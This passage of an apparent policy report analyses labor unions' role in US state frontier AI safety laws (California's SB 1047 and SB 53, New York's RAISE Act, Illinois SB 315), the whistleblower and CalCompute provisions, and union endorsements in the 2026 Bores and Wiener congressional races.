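| Second LOADinG Act | State, county and city agencies | Awaiting Hochul's signature, according to DC 37 in early 2026 |
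| AI WARN Act and Workforce Stabilization Act | Employers | On the state AFL-CIO's list of proposals in May 2026 |
| Workforce reports on AI (S8706B) | Employers with 50 or more workers | Before the legislature in May 2026 |

Performers did better than other private-sector workers. Their two 2025 laws require advertisers and producers to make disclosures or get consent for specific uses. The BOT Act would apply to employers throughout the state, including many who have never thought of themselves as AI companies, so it would probably face broader opposition.

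### The signing at SAG-AFTRA's office

In the second week of December 2025, the same week reports emerged that Hochul wanted to rewrite the RAISE Act, she visited SAG-AFTRA's New York office to sign the two performers' bills. In the New York City Central Labor Council's account, *Gov. Hochul Signs Union-Backed A.I. Bills at SAG-AFTRA New York Office*, Ezra Knight, president of SAG-AFTRA's New York local, said her choice of venue "speaks volumes" and showed that the union was leading the movement to protect workers from the misuse of AI. The statements in that account don't mention the RAISE Act.

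Newsom had done something very similar in 2024, when he signed SAG-AFTRA's bills at its Los Angeles headquarters and, 12 days later, vetoed SB 1047. Photographs with grateful actors help a governor who is about to disappoint AI safety advocates, because they make it harder to call the governor soft on AI.

But there is no evidence that either governor offered SAG-AFTRA a trade, and the calendar explains much of the timing. California governors decide on most bills in September, and New York governors often leave contested ones until December. SAG-AFTRA wrote to Newsom in support of SB 1047 before he signed the union's own bills, but it is not known to have sent Hochul a similar letter about the RAISE Act.

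Parents, rather than unions, objected publicly to the rewrite. Field (2025) reported in *Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill* that more than 150 of them asked Hochul on December 12 to sign the bill without changes. Some blamed AI chatbots and social media for the loss of their children. In a letter that the Tech Oversight Project helped organize, the parents said the bill would stop a company from releasing a model that encouraged minors to harm themselves. This was a generous reading, since the bill's definition of critical harm covered only disasters on a much larger scale. SAG-AFTRA had similarly stretched its reading of SB 1047 to cover deepfakes. New York's unions could have claimed that the RAISE Act would protect jobs, but none is known to have done so.

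No union statement against the rewrite has turned up. A union that hadn't campaigned for the bill had little reason to defend its exact wording, and SAG-AFTRA would have found it awkward to attack Hochul days after hosting her. Unions also had very little time to object, since she signed the bill on December 19. They may have complained to her staff in private.

Even the bill's strongest defenders quickly accepted the rewritten bill. On December 15, The Tech Oversight Project was still urging Hochul to sign the bill as passed and not "water it down". Five days later the group called the signing a victory over Big Tech. In their New York State Senate release, the sponsors emphasized what the new law added to California's, while Tech:NYC (2025), a tech industry group, thanked Hochul for largely aligning it with California's. The sponsors celebrated the law, so a union that kept quiet about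 the rewrite can hardly be said to have abandoned them.

### Illinois

Illinois passed a similar law in 2026 without any visible help from unions. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, and *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. The law requires the largest developers to hire independent auditors every year. *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that the Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 after amendments that reflected requests from Anthropic, the safety group Secure AI, the state's emergency agency and Senate Republicans. *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) reports that both AI companies had hired lobbyists in Springfield. None of these articles names a union supporting or opposing the bill. Unions could still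 have registered a position by filing a witness slip with a committee. *Senate Executive Hearing Details* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026) links to the slips for the May 20 hearing, but it is not established whether any came from a union.

Illinois unions were active on other AI issues that spring. The state AFL-CIO fought a bill to let driverless cars operate in more of the state, according to The Center Square's *Illinois unions seek to kill Waymo-friendly bill in Springfield* (2026). AFSCME Council 31's *AFSCME puts AI on the legislative agenda* describes a bill the public employees' union wrote to stop AI from replacing its members. None of the eight bills in the Senate Democrats' AI package dealt mainly with employers' use of AI (Schweikert, *Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence*, 2026). A separate bill on disclosing AI layoffs, the Illinois General Assembly's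 *SB3571*, had gone to a committee in March. In June, the state AFL-CIO held back its election endorsements because legislators had failed to advance its priorities. Szalinski's *AFL-CIO holding back endorsements over ‘widespread frustration’* (2026) mentions stalled bills on unemployment benefits and pensions, and the federation's anger at Pritzker for pausing data center tax credits. Because OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, its sponsors could do without a union campaign.

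## What the sponsors gave unions

Unlike the sponsors of the Illinois law, Wiener had most of the AI industry against him in 2024, so he had a stronger reason to offer unions something for their support. Both of his bills protect whistleblowers and give unions a place in planning a state computing center, which look like offers to labor. He also voted for SB 7, the unions' bill on automated firing.

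None of this proves that the sponsors struck a bargain with unions. A change to a bill, a vote or a public commitment counts as a concession here only if it followed a union's request and the sponsor would probably not have done it otherwise, so a senator's vote for a bill he already supported does not count.

A concession is rated "shown" if documents establish the union's request and the sponsor's change and give good reason to connect them. It is rated "plausible" if the timing fits but no request is on record. It is rated "absent" if there is no sign that a union was involved, or if the sponsor would almost certainly have acted the same way without a union's involvement. Unions and legislators settle many things in private, so an "absent" rating doesn't prove that no union asked.

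### Whistleblower protections

Wiener's first safety bill, SB 1047, included whistleblower protections when he introduced it in February 2024, almost two months before a union first appeared on a list of its supporters. The original text would have barred developers from silencing or punishing an employee who told the attorney general that the company was breaking the bill's main safety rules. By the time the California Legislature passed the bill in August, the whistleblower section had grown from a few short clauses to more than two pages. Wiener's later bill, SB 53, kept only some of those protections.

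| | SB 1047 as introduced | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could report | The developer's employees | Employees of the developer and its contractors, corporate officers, and individual contractors and unpaid advisors who work on critical risks | The developer's employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents | An early print covered contractors, but the passed text had no whistleblower section |
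| To whom | Attorney general | Attorney general, Labor Commissioner or an anonymous internal channel | Attorney general, federal authorities, certain people inside the company or, at large developers, an anonymous internal channel | No provision in the passed text |
| About what | Breaches of the main safety rules | Breaches of those rules, or an unreasonable risk of critical harm from any AI model | Violations of the law, or a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk | No provision in the passed text |
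| Remedy | Court orders | Court orders, and civil penalties that the attorney general could seek | Court orders and attorney's fees | No provision in the passed text |

SB 1047's whistleblower protections made the biggest difference to union members by covering contractors' employees. Suppose a janitor employed by a cleaning company finds that an AI developer leaves the room containing its most powerful model unlocked at night. The bill required reasonable physical security, so she could probably have reported the unlocked room to the Labor Commissioner, and the cleaning company could not have fired her for it.

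SB 53's new protections don't cover the janitor, because she neither works for the developer nor manages its risks. She would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which would protect her report only if she had reason to believe that the developer had broken a law. One example would be the developer ignoring a security promise in its own published framework, which she is unlikely to have read.

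SB 53 adds some protection for the few people it covers. Suppose a tester discovers that a model can give expert help with a biological weapon, but the company has followed its framework and broken no law. If she goes to the attorney general, the general law may not protect her, but SB 53 does as long as she has reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial. SB 53 also protects her if she goes to a federal authority, which SB 1047 didn't mention.

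If the company then fires her, she must first show that her report was probably a contributing factor. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. While the case continues, she can ask a court for a temporary order against the company. The judge must consider whether her treatment would discourage colleagues from speaking up, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. A colleague in sales who reported the same danger would have none of these new rights.

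No union is known to have asked for any of this. AI workers, few of whom belong to unions, seem to have had more influence in 2024. When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered SB 1047 in June, its staff began their analysis with a long quotation from "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter from current and former OpenAI employees. They also recorded Wiener's commitment to keep working on the whistleblower section. The additions came later that summer.

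SEIU California had joined the bill's supporters by then. It represents janitors, many of whom work for contractors, so it may have wanted the wider coverage. But the final text also protected corporate officers and unpaid advisors, whom unions don't usually represent. The drafters probably included unpaid advisors to cover the outside experts who test AI models. It is barely plausible that the contractor clause was a concession to SEIU, and there is no evidence that the rest of the whistleblower section was.

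The influence of safety advocates and academics also explains SB 53's whistleblower protections better than union influence does. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, the bill's supporters told legislators that it followed the governor's working group, which had noted that dangerous conduct may violate company policy without breaking any law. The group's work can't be the whole explanation, because the Senate Judiciary Committee had already considered a version with whistleblower protections in the spring of 2025, before the group's final report. Wiener had most likely carried the idea over from SB 1047, and the report then gave him a good argument for keeping it. The Signals Network, a nonprofit that helps whistleblowers, also supported SB 53.

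There is no evidence of a concession in New York either. No union is known to have asked for the RAISE Act's whistleblower section or objected when it was removed. The loss probably mattered less than the one in California. Since 2022, New York's general whistleblower law has covered independent contractors and protected reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the employer has broken no law.

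### CalCompute and its labor seats

CalCompute is a plan for a large public cluster of linked computers that university researchers and startups could use to develop and study AI. It is meant to give them computing power that few can afford. The Senate Judiciary Committee's 2024 analysis of SB 1047 quoted a Washington Post report that Stanford's language-processing group had 68 of the specialized chips used for AI, while Meta aimed to acquire 350,000.

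The idea for CalCompute doesn't appear to have come from unions. Economic Security California Action, one of the sponsors of SB 1047, promoted it in *Landmark CA legislation would create ‘public cloud’ allowing equitable AI access* (2024) as a way to boost innovation, research and disaster response. Even the Chamber of Progress, a tech industry group that opposed the bill, praised the plan. CalCompute gave universities and small companies a reason to like a bill that otherwise imposed duties, and would have done so without union involvement.

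SB 1047 originally told the state's Department of Technology to hire consultants, including representatives of national laboratories and public universities, along with professional associations or private companies, but it didn't mention labor. The June committee analysis described the same plan. The summary on Plural Policy's *Scott Wiener*, a page that tracks his bills, reflects that committee's amendments and still refers to consultants. The provision for unions therefore seems to have been added between those amendments and the bill's final passage at the end of August.

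The final text of SB 1047 replaced the consultants with a 14-member consortium. Officials would have chosen its members from five groups, including "representatives of impacted workforce labor organizations," but the bill didn't say how many seats unions would get. The state's Secretary of Government Operations would have chosen eight members, and the leaders of the Senate and the Assembly three each.

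SB 53 is more generous. As passed by the California Legislature, it divides the 14 seats as follows:

- four for universities, other research institutions and national laboratories, filled by the Secretary of Government Operations;
- three for labor organizations, filled by the Speaker of the Assembly;
- three for ethicists, consumer advocates and other public interest groups, filled by the Senate Rules Committee;
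- four for experts in technology and AI, filled by the Secretary of Government Operations.

Labor therefore gets as many seats as all the public interest groups combined. The consortium must also follow labor laws and recommend how CalCompute can "prioritize the use of the current public sector workforce". Public employees' unions are typically concerned about this because they don't want the state to hire contractors for work their members could do.

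The labor seats are the most plausible concession to unions in any of the three bills, but no letter or testimony shows that a union requested them. If one did, SEIU, whose members include public employees, is the most obvious candidate. Wiener's staff may instead have added labor because they wanted to place CalCompute within the University of California, a large employer with many unionized workers. Or they may have drawn up a list of interested groups and included unions along with the ethicists.

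The seats also can't explain all of labor's support. The Iron Workers and SEIU California backed SB 1047 when it still gave labor no role in CalCompute, though Wiener could have promised them one privately. The seats better explain the state labor federation's support, because the federation is known to have backed only SB 53, which guaranteed the three seats.

Labor's three seats on the consortium have little practical value. Members are reimbursed for expenses but not paid, and the consortium dissolves when it delivers its report, due by January 1, 2027. The eight members chosen by the Secretary of Government Operations, who works for the governor, can easily outvote labor's three. The consortium can't begin work until the legislature funds it, and it is unclear whether the legislature has done so. The agency estimated a cost of $2.5 million and expected to use contract workers for the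 planning, although the project is supposed to favor public employees.

SB 1047 reserved no seat for labor on its Board of Frontier Models, which would have had real power over AI companies. The state's auditing rules and its guidance on preventing critical harm would have needed the board's approval. The board grew from five members in June 2024 to nine in the final bill, with places for experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety. A union representative could have joined only through one of the two seats that the Senate Rules Committee could fill with anyone it chose. The RAISE Act offered unions no equivalent of the CalCompute seats, because New York was already setting up a public computing cluster separately.

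### What the bills leave out

None of the three safety bills restricts AI-related layoffs, workplace surveillance or automated dismissal. A union that wanted the sponsors to use their bills to help its members would have asked for one of these restrictions first, but no such request is known. SAG-AFTRA, in its letter about SB 1047, and Wayne Spence, in his op-ed about the RAISE Act, each asked a governor to sign the bill as it stood.

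Unions had sensible reasons not to ask for workplace rules in Wiener's bill. A California bill must keep to a single subject. Courts apply that rule loosely, but a ban on automated firing would have fit poorly in a bill about how companies train AI models, and it would have added opponents. By 2025 unions had SB 7. Their own federation was its sponsoring organization and could help decide which provisions to give up, so they had little to gain from putting the same rules in Wiener's bill.

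SB 53 doesn't block such rules either. It overrides only city and county laws passed since the start of 2025 that deal specifically with how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so a city could still regulate surveillance in warehouses. SB 7 would have gone further by expressly letting cities protect workers more strongly than the state did. There is no evidence that the safety bills included a concession to unions on workplace rules, or that Wiener or Bores turned a union down.

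### Votes and bills outside the safety laws

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses records that Wiener voted for SB 7 at least twice, in the Senate Judiciary Committee on April 29, 2025, and in the final vote in September. The April vote is better evidence of his views because the bill still contained provisions that the Assembly later removed, such as workers' right to sue. Wiener had therefore supported a tougher bill than the one Newsom vetoed.

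Wiener's votes for SB 7 still don't meet the test for a concession. The state labor federation wanted them, but the committee approved the bill 11 to 2, and no Democrat voted against it there or on the Senate floor. The bill would have passed without him, and a Democrat from San Francisco would have needed an unusual reason to oppose it. The votes are good evidence that he agreed with labor on automated firing, but there is no evidence of a bargain.

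Large Democratic majorities also backed the 2026 workplace bills. The Senate passed an early version of the bill on AI-related layoffs by 28 to 9, according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026). On August 28 the Senate passed AB 1883, the bill on surveillance tools, by the same margin. In *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills*, the California Farm Bureau calls that a party-line vote and complains that the bill would let employees sue their employers.

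Wiener probably voted with his party on AB 1883, SB 951 and SB 947, but his individual votes are not established. He was not the lead author of any of the four workplace AI laws that the state labor federation celebrated that September. Writing one would have been a much clearer favor to labor than voting for bills that were going to pass anyway. A senator can carry a limited number of bills each session, and he used some of his on frontier AI.

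It is unclear whether Bores sponsored or co-sponsored New York's main workplace AI bills, such as the BOT Act, the LOADinG Acts or the AI WARN Act. His op-ed with Spence and his appearance at District Council 37's summit show that he wanted to work with unions, but neither involved a vote or a change to a bill.

The evidence is slightly better for Gounardes, who backed the unions' NY FAIR News Act. A public commitment can be a concession, and this one plausibly was, though he also had his own reasons to support the bill.

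### What industry got

The same test gives a very different result for the AI industry. In April 2024, trade associations complained that SB 1047 relied on a new and unclear concept, "hazardous capability", and would cover companies that merely adapted somebody else's model. The final bill doesn't use the term. It covers a company that adapts a powerful model only if the work takes enormous computing power and costs more than $10 million.

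Some of this might have happened without lobbying. Committee staff had independently found a problem with the rules on adapted models, because a small amount of extra training can make a safe model dangerous. But Wiener also amended the bill in response to Anthropic's complaints, so he made at least some concessions to industry.

The first and last versions of SB 1047 differ in other ways that helped AI companies:

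- The original barred a developer from starting to train a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The final version restricted only the model's use and release.
- The original required some safety certifications under penalty of perjury. The final version required a signed statement of compliance.
- The original created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and let it charge developers fees. The final version had no such division and no fees.
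- The original required large developers and computing providers to publish their prices and not discriminate between customers. The final version left this out.

Even a close ally had little protection. Economic Security California Action had argued at length for the pricing rule and, as a sponsoring organization, had made a much larger commitment than any union, but it still lost the provision.

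The same thing happened on a smaller scale with SB 53. In 2025, Wiener dropped whistleblower coverage for contractors, which SEIU may have won the year before, to meet objections and make the bill easier to pass.

AI companies had more to bargain with than unions did. They could persuade a governor to veto a bill, as happened with SB 1047, and Wiener could weaken their opposition by addressing their objections. The unions that registered support had already given Wiener what he wanted from them. They could have threatened to withdraw that support, but there is no sign that any did.

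## Whether unions stood by Bores and Wiener in the 2026 elections

In April 2026, SEIU California withdrew its endorsement of Scott Wiener, who was running for Congress in San Francisco, though it is not known to have withdrawn its support for his AI safety bills. Most of the state's labor movement supported another Democrat, Connie Chan, but Wiener won. In Manhattan, much of New York's labor movement supported Alex Bores, who lost.

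Bores and Wiener had each sponsored a well-known AI safety law, and both wanted to replace a retiring Democrat in a heavily Democratic district. If unions had chosen candidates mainly for their work on AI safety, the two should have received similar treatment.

### The unions behind Bores

New York's 12th congressional district covers the middle of Manhattan. Eight Democrats ran in the June 23 primary to succeed Jerry Nadler. Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul backed Micah Lasher, a former Nadler aide who, like Bores, was a member of the state Assembly. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, was the best-known of the other candidates.

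District Council 37, the union of city employees, endorsed Bores in March, City & State (2026) reported, two months after he spoke at its summit. The state's communications workers endorsed him in April, and the city's teachers' union, the United Federation of Teachers (UFT), did so in May. According to City & State's *UFT backs Alex Bores in NY-12* (2026), the UFT endorsement gave him "a monopoly of support from educators", because he already had the statewide teachers' union and the union for staff at the City University of New York. The regional auto workers' union, the retail workers' union, the New York City Central Labor Council and the state AFL-CIO also supported him. Lasher and Schlossberg appear to have had some union backing, but it is not established which unions backed them.

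Mario Cilento, president of the New York State AFL-CIO, called Bores "the union movement's clear choice" in a statement attacking the billionaires spending against him. He credited Bores with passing laws that help working people, "including legislation to address the negative impacts of AI".

Cilento didn't say which legislation he meant. He may have had the RAISE Act in mind, since it was the best-known AI law Bores had passed. But "negative impacts" also closely matches the federation's wording for AI's effects on jobs. The federation has no known statement on the RAISE Act, so this ambiguous phrase is the closest it came to praising the law.

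Other unions were no more specific:

- UFT president Michael Mulgrew told City & State that Bores had "demanded tighter regulations on AI" and that "Big Tech billionaires" wanted to silence him.
- UAW Region 9A's *NYC CAP Announces Fourth Round of 2026 Endorsements* (2026) quotes the auto workers' regional director, Brandon Mancilla, predicting that Bores would lead in Congress on "regulating AI and passing Medicare for All".
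- The retail workers' union, RWDSU (2026), said he was building a coalition to "take on the AI oligarchs".
- CWA District 1's *Communications Workers of America District 1 Announces New York State Endorsements* (2026) praised his work on "regulations that protect jobs" and didn't mention AI in its case for him.

None of these statements names the RAISE Act or refers to catastrophic risk. Those from the state federation, the teachers and the retail workers focus on rich men trying to buy an election. Leading the Future, the AI industry's super PAC, had made Bores its main target, and its spending turned AI regulation into the kind of fight unions have long had with wealthy employers. Union leaders could join that fight without having a view on whether an AI model might help someone build a biological weapon.

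### Reasons that had nothing to do with AI

Unions had plenty of reasons to choose Bores apart from his AI bill. When he first ran for the Assembly in 2022, six regional union councils, including the auto workers', endorsed him and none endorsed his competitors, according to Our Town's *Alex Bores Leads AD 73 Race In Labor Endorsements* (2022). The communications workers noted in 2026 that he grew up in a household that belonged to their union, and Mancilla said he had walked the auto workers' picket lines.

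They also had reasons to reject Lasher. He had worked for the charter school movement, first for Mayor Michael Bloomberg and then for the advocacy group StudentsFirstNY. Charter schools receive public money but operate independently of the school district, and most of their teachers have no union. City & State reported that the UFT's close ties to the West Side Democratic club behind Lasher would normally have led it to support him. The union had endorsed him for the Assembly in 2024 despite his charter school work, but in 2026 it preferred another candidate.

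When Bloomberg gave $10 million to a super PAC supporting Lasher, the retail workers' union also criticized him, reminding voters that as mayor he had tried to cut city workers' pension and health benefits.

Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. A union that only wanted a RAISE Act supporter in Congress could have backed either man, though Bores had written the bill and knew far more about it. The moratorium may have made construction workers less likely to support Lasher.

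### Volunteers against super PACs

A union's endorsement usually comes with practical help. NYSUT (2026), the statewide teachers' union, promises its endorsed candidates donations as well as phone calls, door knocking and leafleting by its members. Cilento conceded that billionaires would always outspend workers, but said billionaires could never match the "thousands of volunteer hours" that union members give. It is unclear how many hours union members gave Bores.

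If ten unions had each given Bores the legal maximum of $5,000 for the primary, he would have received $50,000. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, put spending for Bores by super PACs that favor AI safety rules at $19 million and spending against him by Leading the Future at $8 million. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* gives about the same figure for Leading the Future but only $13 million for Public First, the Anthropic-backed network that supported Bores. The $19 million may include spending by other groups.

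Even on the lower figure, Public First spent 260 times as much as those ten hypothetical unions. The comparison understates labor's help in one way, because a colleague at the door may well persuade a voter who ignored mailers. But it suggests that Bores didn't depend on unions for money. Public First's spending also complicates the unions' account of the race as workers against AI billionaires, since a large AI company was helping to fund their candidate's side. None of the union statements quoted above mentions the company's funding.

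Lasher won with 41,940 votes (38.9%) to Bores's 37,637 (34.9%). In his victory speech, he told the two AI companies that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you". Rogelberg reports that Lasher also pledged to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores.

The state federation then endorsed Lasher. Its list for the November election (New York State AFL-CIO, 2026) also includes Andrew Gounardes, who carried the RAISE Act in the state Senate, and Hochul, who weakened it. The auto workers had endorsed Gounardes too. These endorsements show little about the unions' views on AI. The federation's list covers most seats in the legislature and includes a number of Republicans, and nobody could have expected the federation to keep campaigning for Bores after he conceded.

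### Labor's candidate in San Francisco

Wiener entered the race for Nancy Pelosi's seat in October 2025, a month before she announced her retirement. In California, the top two candidates in a primary advance to the November election regardless of party. Wiener and Chan, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, finished ahead of Saikat Chakrabarti in June 2026, so two Democrats faced each other in the fall.

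Most of organized labor backed Chan. Mission Local reported that her website displayed the logos of 40 unions. Her supporters included the San Francisco Labor Council, the California Teachers Association and the California Federation of Labor Unions, which had registered support for Wiener's SB 53 the year before.

After the primary, Rudy Gonzalez took leave from his job as a leader of the San Francisco Building & Construction Trades Council to run Chan's campaign for the rest of the race. Mission Local (2026) quoted Gordon Mar, a former supervisor and longtime union organizer, as saying that this went "way beyond the usual boots on the ground or financial contributions". Unions also provided most of the money for an independent committee that campaigned for Chan and could accept unlimited donations.

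### SEIU California and Proposition D

SEIU California had at first endorsed both Chan and Wiener as a compromise. Locals elsewhere in the state wanted Wiener because of his record on the state budget and transportation, Mission Local reported, but SEIU Local 1021, which represents government and healthcare workers in San Francisco, wanted to endorse only Chan. Its members disliked Wiener's state bills to speed up housing construction and his reluctance to call Israel's actions in Gaza a genocide, but the other locals outvoted them.

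Proposition D reopened the question of union support. San Francisco unions, including SEIU locals, had put the measure, known informally as the "Overpaid CEO Tax", on the city's June ballot. It would tax companies whose chief executive earns more than 100 times as much as their median employee. Supporters wanted the money to help close a $650 million city deficit and prevent layoffs. Many of the jobs at risk belonged to the kind of public employees SEIU Local 1021 represents.

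Wiener and the mayor, Daniel Lurie, opposed the measure, arguing that it would drive businesses out of the city. Wiener said that downtown was still recovering from the pandemic and that he would instead work in Congress for higher taxes on large corporations. SEIU California then dropped him and kept Chan. Theresa Rutherford, who leads Local 1021 and sits on SEIU California's board, said a candidate's position on the tax "reveals who is standing with working people".

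Local 1021 had never wanted to endorse Wiener, so Proposition D was probably more of an opportunity to oppose him than the reason for doing so. The change of mind in the rest of the state organization matters more. Those locals already knew about the disputes over housing and Gaza when they voted for him. The tax was new, and it made him hard to defend to a union whose members stood to lose their jobs without it.

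Dropping Wiener also allowed SEIU to spend any money for the race entirely on Chan. Under the joint endorsement, it would have had to divide that money equally between the two campaigns.

### Housing, and the unions that stayed

Wiener has spent years trying to get more homes built, but the construction unions objected to who would build them. Larry Mazzola Jr., president of the building trades council, complained to members in 2024 that Wiener was trying to "strip away 'skilled & trained' language" from housing bills. That language requires contractors to use a minimum share of workers who have completed an approved apprenticeship, and unions help run many of these programs. Without it, a developer can more easily hire nonunion crews. The political consultant Jim Ross told Mission Local that Wiener favors housing but "not necessarily" housing "built by union labor".

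The California Conference of Carpenters, by contrast, endorsed Wiener. Its members build a lot of housing, so they probably expected to gain more from faster approvals than they lost from weaker hiring rules. Mike Casey, president of the San Francisco Labor Council, accused Wiener of "pitting one set of unions against another".

Wiener also kept the support of the National Union of Healthcare Workers, which had endorsed him in 2025. Mission Local attributes the union's support partly to his legislation on access to mental health care and on pay disparities affecting mental health workers. The public employees' union AFSCME also supported him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat*.

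His most famous labor supporter was Dolores Huerta, who co-founded the United Farm Workers with Cesar Chavez. Sal Rosselli, the healthcare union's president emeritus and an old ally of hers, suggested that the campaign ask her. Huerta had worked with Wiener on bills, including one to change the state's estate tax. She endorses candidates independently of the farm workers' union, which Chan's campaign was courting at the time. Casey said he couldn't recall her supporting a candidate before whom both the state and the San Francisco labor movements had rejected.

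### AI as a reason for or against Wiener

No union cites AI in Mission Local's accounts of why unions supported or opposed Wiener. Martha Hawthorne, a member of Local 1021's political committee, said Chan had a better record on union rights, affordable housing, tenant protections, public services and taxes on billionaires. Some of the 40 unions listed on Chan's website may have mentioned AI in their own announcements. It is unclear whether SAG-AFTRA, which had urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, took a side.

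Wiener told voters that corporations should pay tax on the extra profits they make by replacing workers with AI, according to KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*. This proposal is closer to what unions have asked for than anything in SB 53, and it resembles the tax that New York's state labor federation supports, but there is no sign that it won him any union's backing.

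Wiener's campaign also gave critics of AI a reason to attack him. In August it launched a chatbot that parodied Chan and advertised it on billboards. Pelosi and other Democratic women signed a letter condemning this as a "gross misuse of technology", and Wiener apologized and took the site down. The Los Angeles Times reports that he had sought wealthy tech leaders' cooperation on AI rules and that some of them backed his campaign. A union suspicious of the industry could have criticized him for either, but the unions' known complaints were about a city tax, housing and Gaza.

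Chan conceded on November 4, the day after the election. At that point Wiener led 55% to 44% with about 57% of the vote counted, according to Associated Press figures reported by KTVU. Chan expected the margin to narrow significantly, so the final gap may have been smaller.

### Supporting the bill and supporting the sponsor

The unions that had supported safety bills were mostly not the ones that supported the bills' sponsors in 2026.

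| Organization | Position on the safety bills | Choice in the 2026 race |
|---|---|---|
| SEIU California | Registered support for SB 1047 and SB 53 | Wiener and Chan, then Chan alone |
| California Federation of Labor Unions | Registered support for SB 53 | Chan |
| National Union of Healthcare Workers | Not on the official lists of supporters | Wiener |
| California Conference of Carpenters | Not on the official lists of supporters | Wiener |
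| New York State AFL-CIO | No known statement on the RAISE Act | Bores, then Lasher after the primary |
| District Council 37 | Left the RAISE Act off its list of AI bills | Bores |
| Communications Workers of America | No known statement on the RAISE Act | Bores |
| State and city teachers' unions | No known statement on the RAISE Act | Bores |

The Iron Workers registered support for both of Wiener's bills, and Wayne Spence, president of the Public Employees Federation, campaigned for the RAISE Act with Bores. It is unclear whom either union supported for Congress, and the answer could change the findings above.

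The mismatch makes sense if unions treat a bill and a candidate as separate decisions. SEIU California could support SB 53 because the bill required nothing of its members and Wiener's opinion of Proposition D was irrelevant to it. Choosing a member of Congress was different because one person can hold a seat like Pelosi's for decades. Wiener had given unions specific reasons to distrust him on housing and taxes, and his votes for SB 7 weren't enough to make up for them.

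In New York, no union is known to have made the RAISE Act its main argument for Bores, so his union endorsements are weak evidence that labor wanted to reward him for sponsoring a frontier AI safety law.

### What two elections can say about labor's value

Two races can't show that union support is worth little, even though Bores lost with it and Wiener won without most of it. Suppose union volunteers brought Bores 3,000 votes he would not otherwise have had. Without them, he would have lost by more than 7,000 votes instead of 4,303. The results would look just as bad for labor as if the volunteers had brought him no votes.

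The candidates also differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of union support. Lasher had the support of the governor and the retiring congressman, as well as Bloomberg's $10 million. Wiener had spent almost ten years in the state Senate, written more than 100 laws and won the endorsement of the state and local Democratic parties. Without labor's support, Chan might not have come as close as she did. San Francisco's unions have about 100,000 members, according to Mission Local, and the district has some 471,000 registered voters. It is not established how many of those members live in the district or how they voted.

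The Manhattan primary result is somewhat discouraging for labor. Organized volunteers usually matter most when few people vote, and only about 108,000 people voted. The unions had promised thousands of hours of work, but Bores still lost to Lasher. Bores would have won if 2,152 of Lasher's voters had chosen him instead.

Bores gained ground during the spring, from between 9% and 20% in February polls to between 20% and 26% in mid-May. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports safety laws, told Axios that a backlash against Leading the Future's attacks had lifted Bores from single digits. But Public First was also spending millions to support him, and most of the big union endorsements came between March and May. The same voters may have been exposed to all three, so the vote totals can't show which of them worked.
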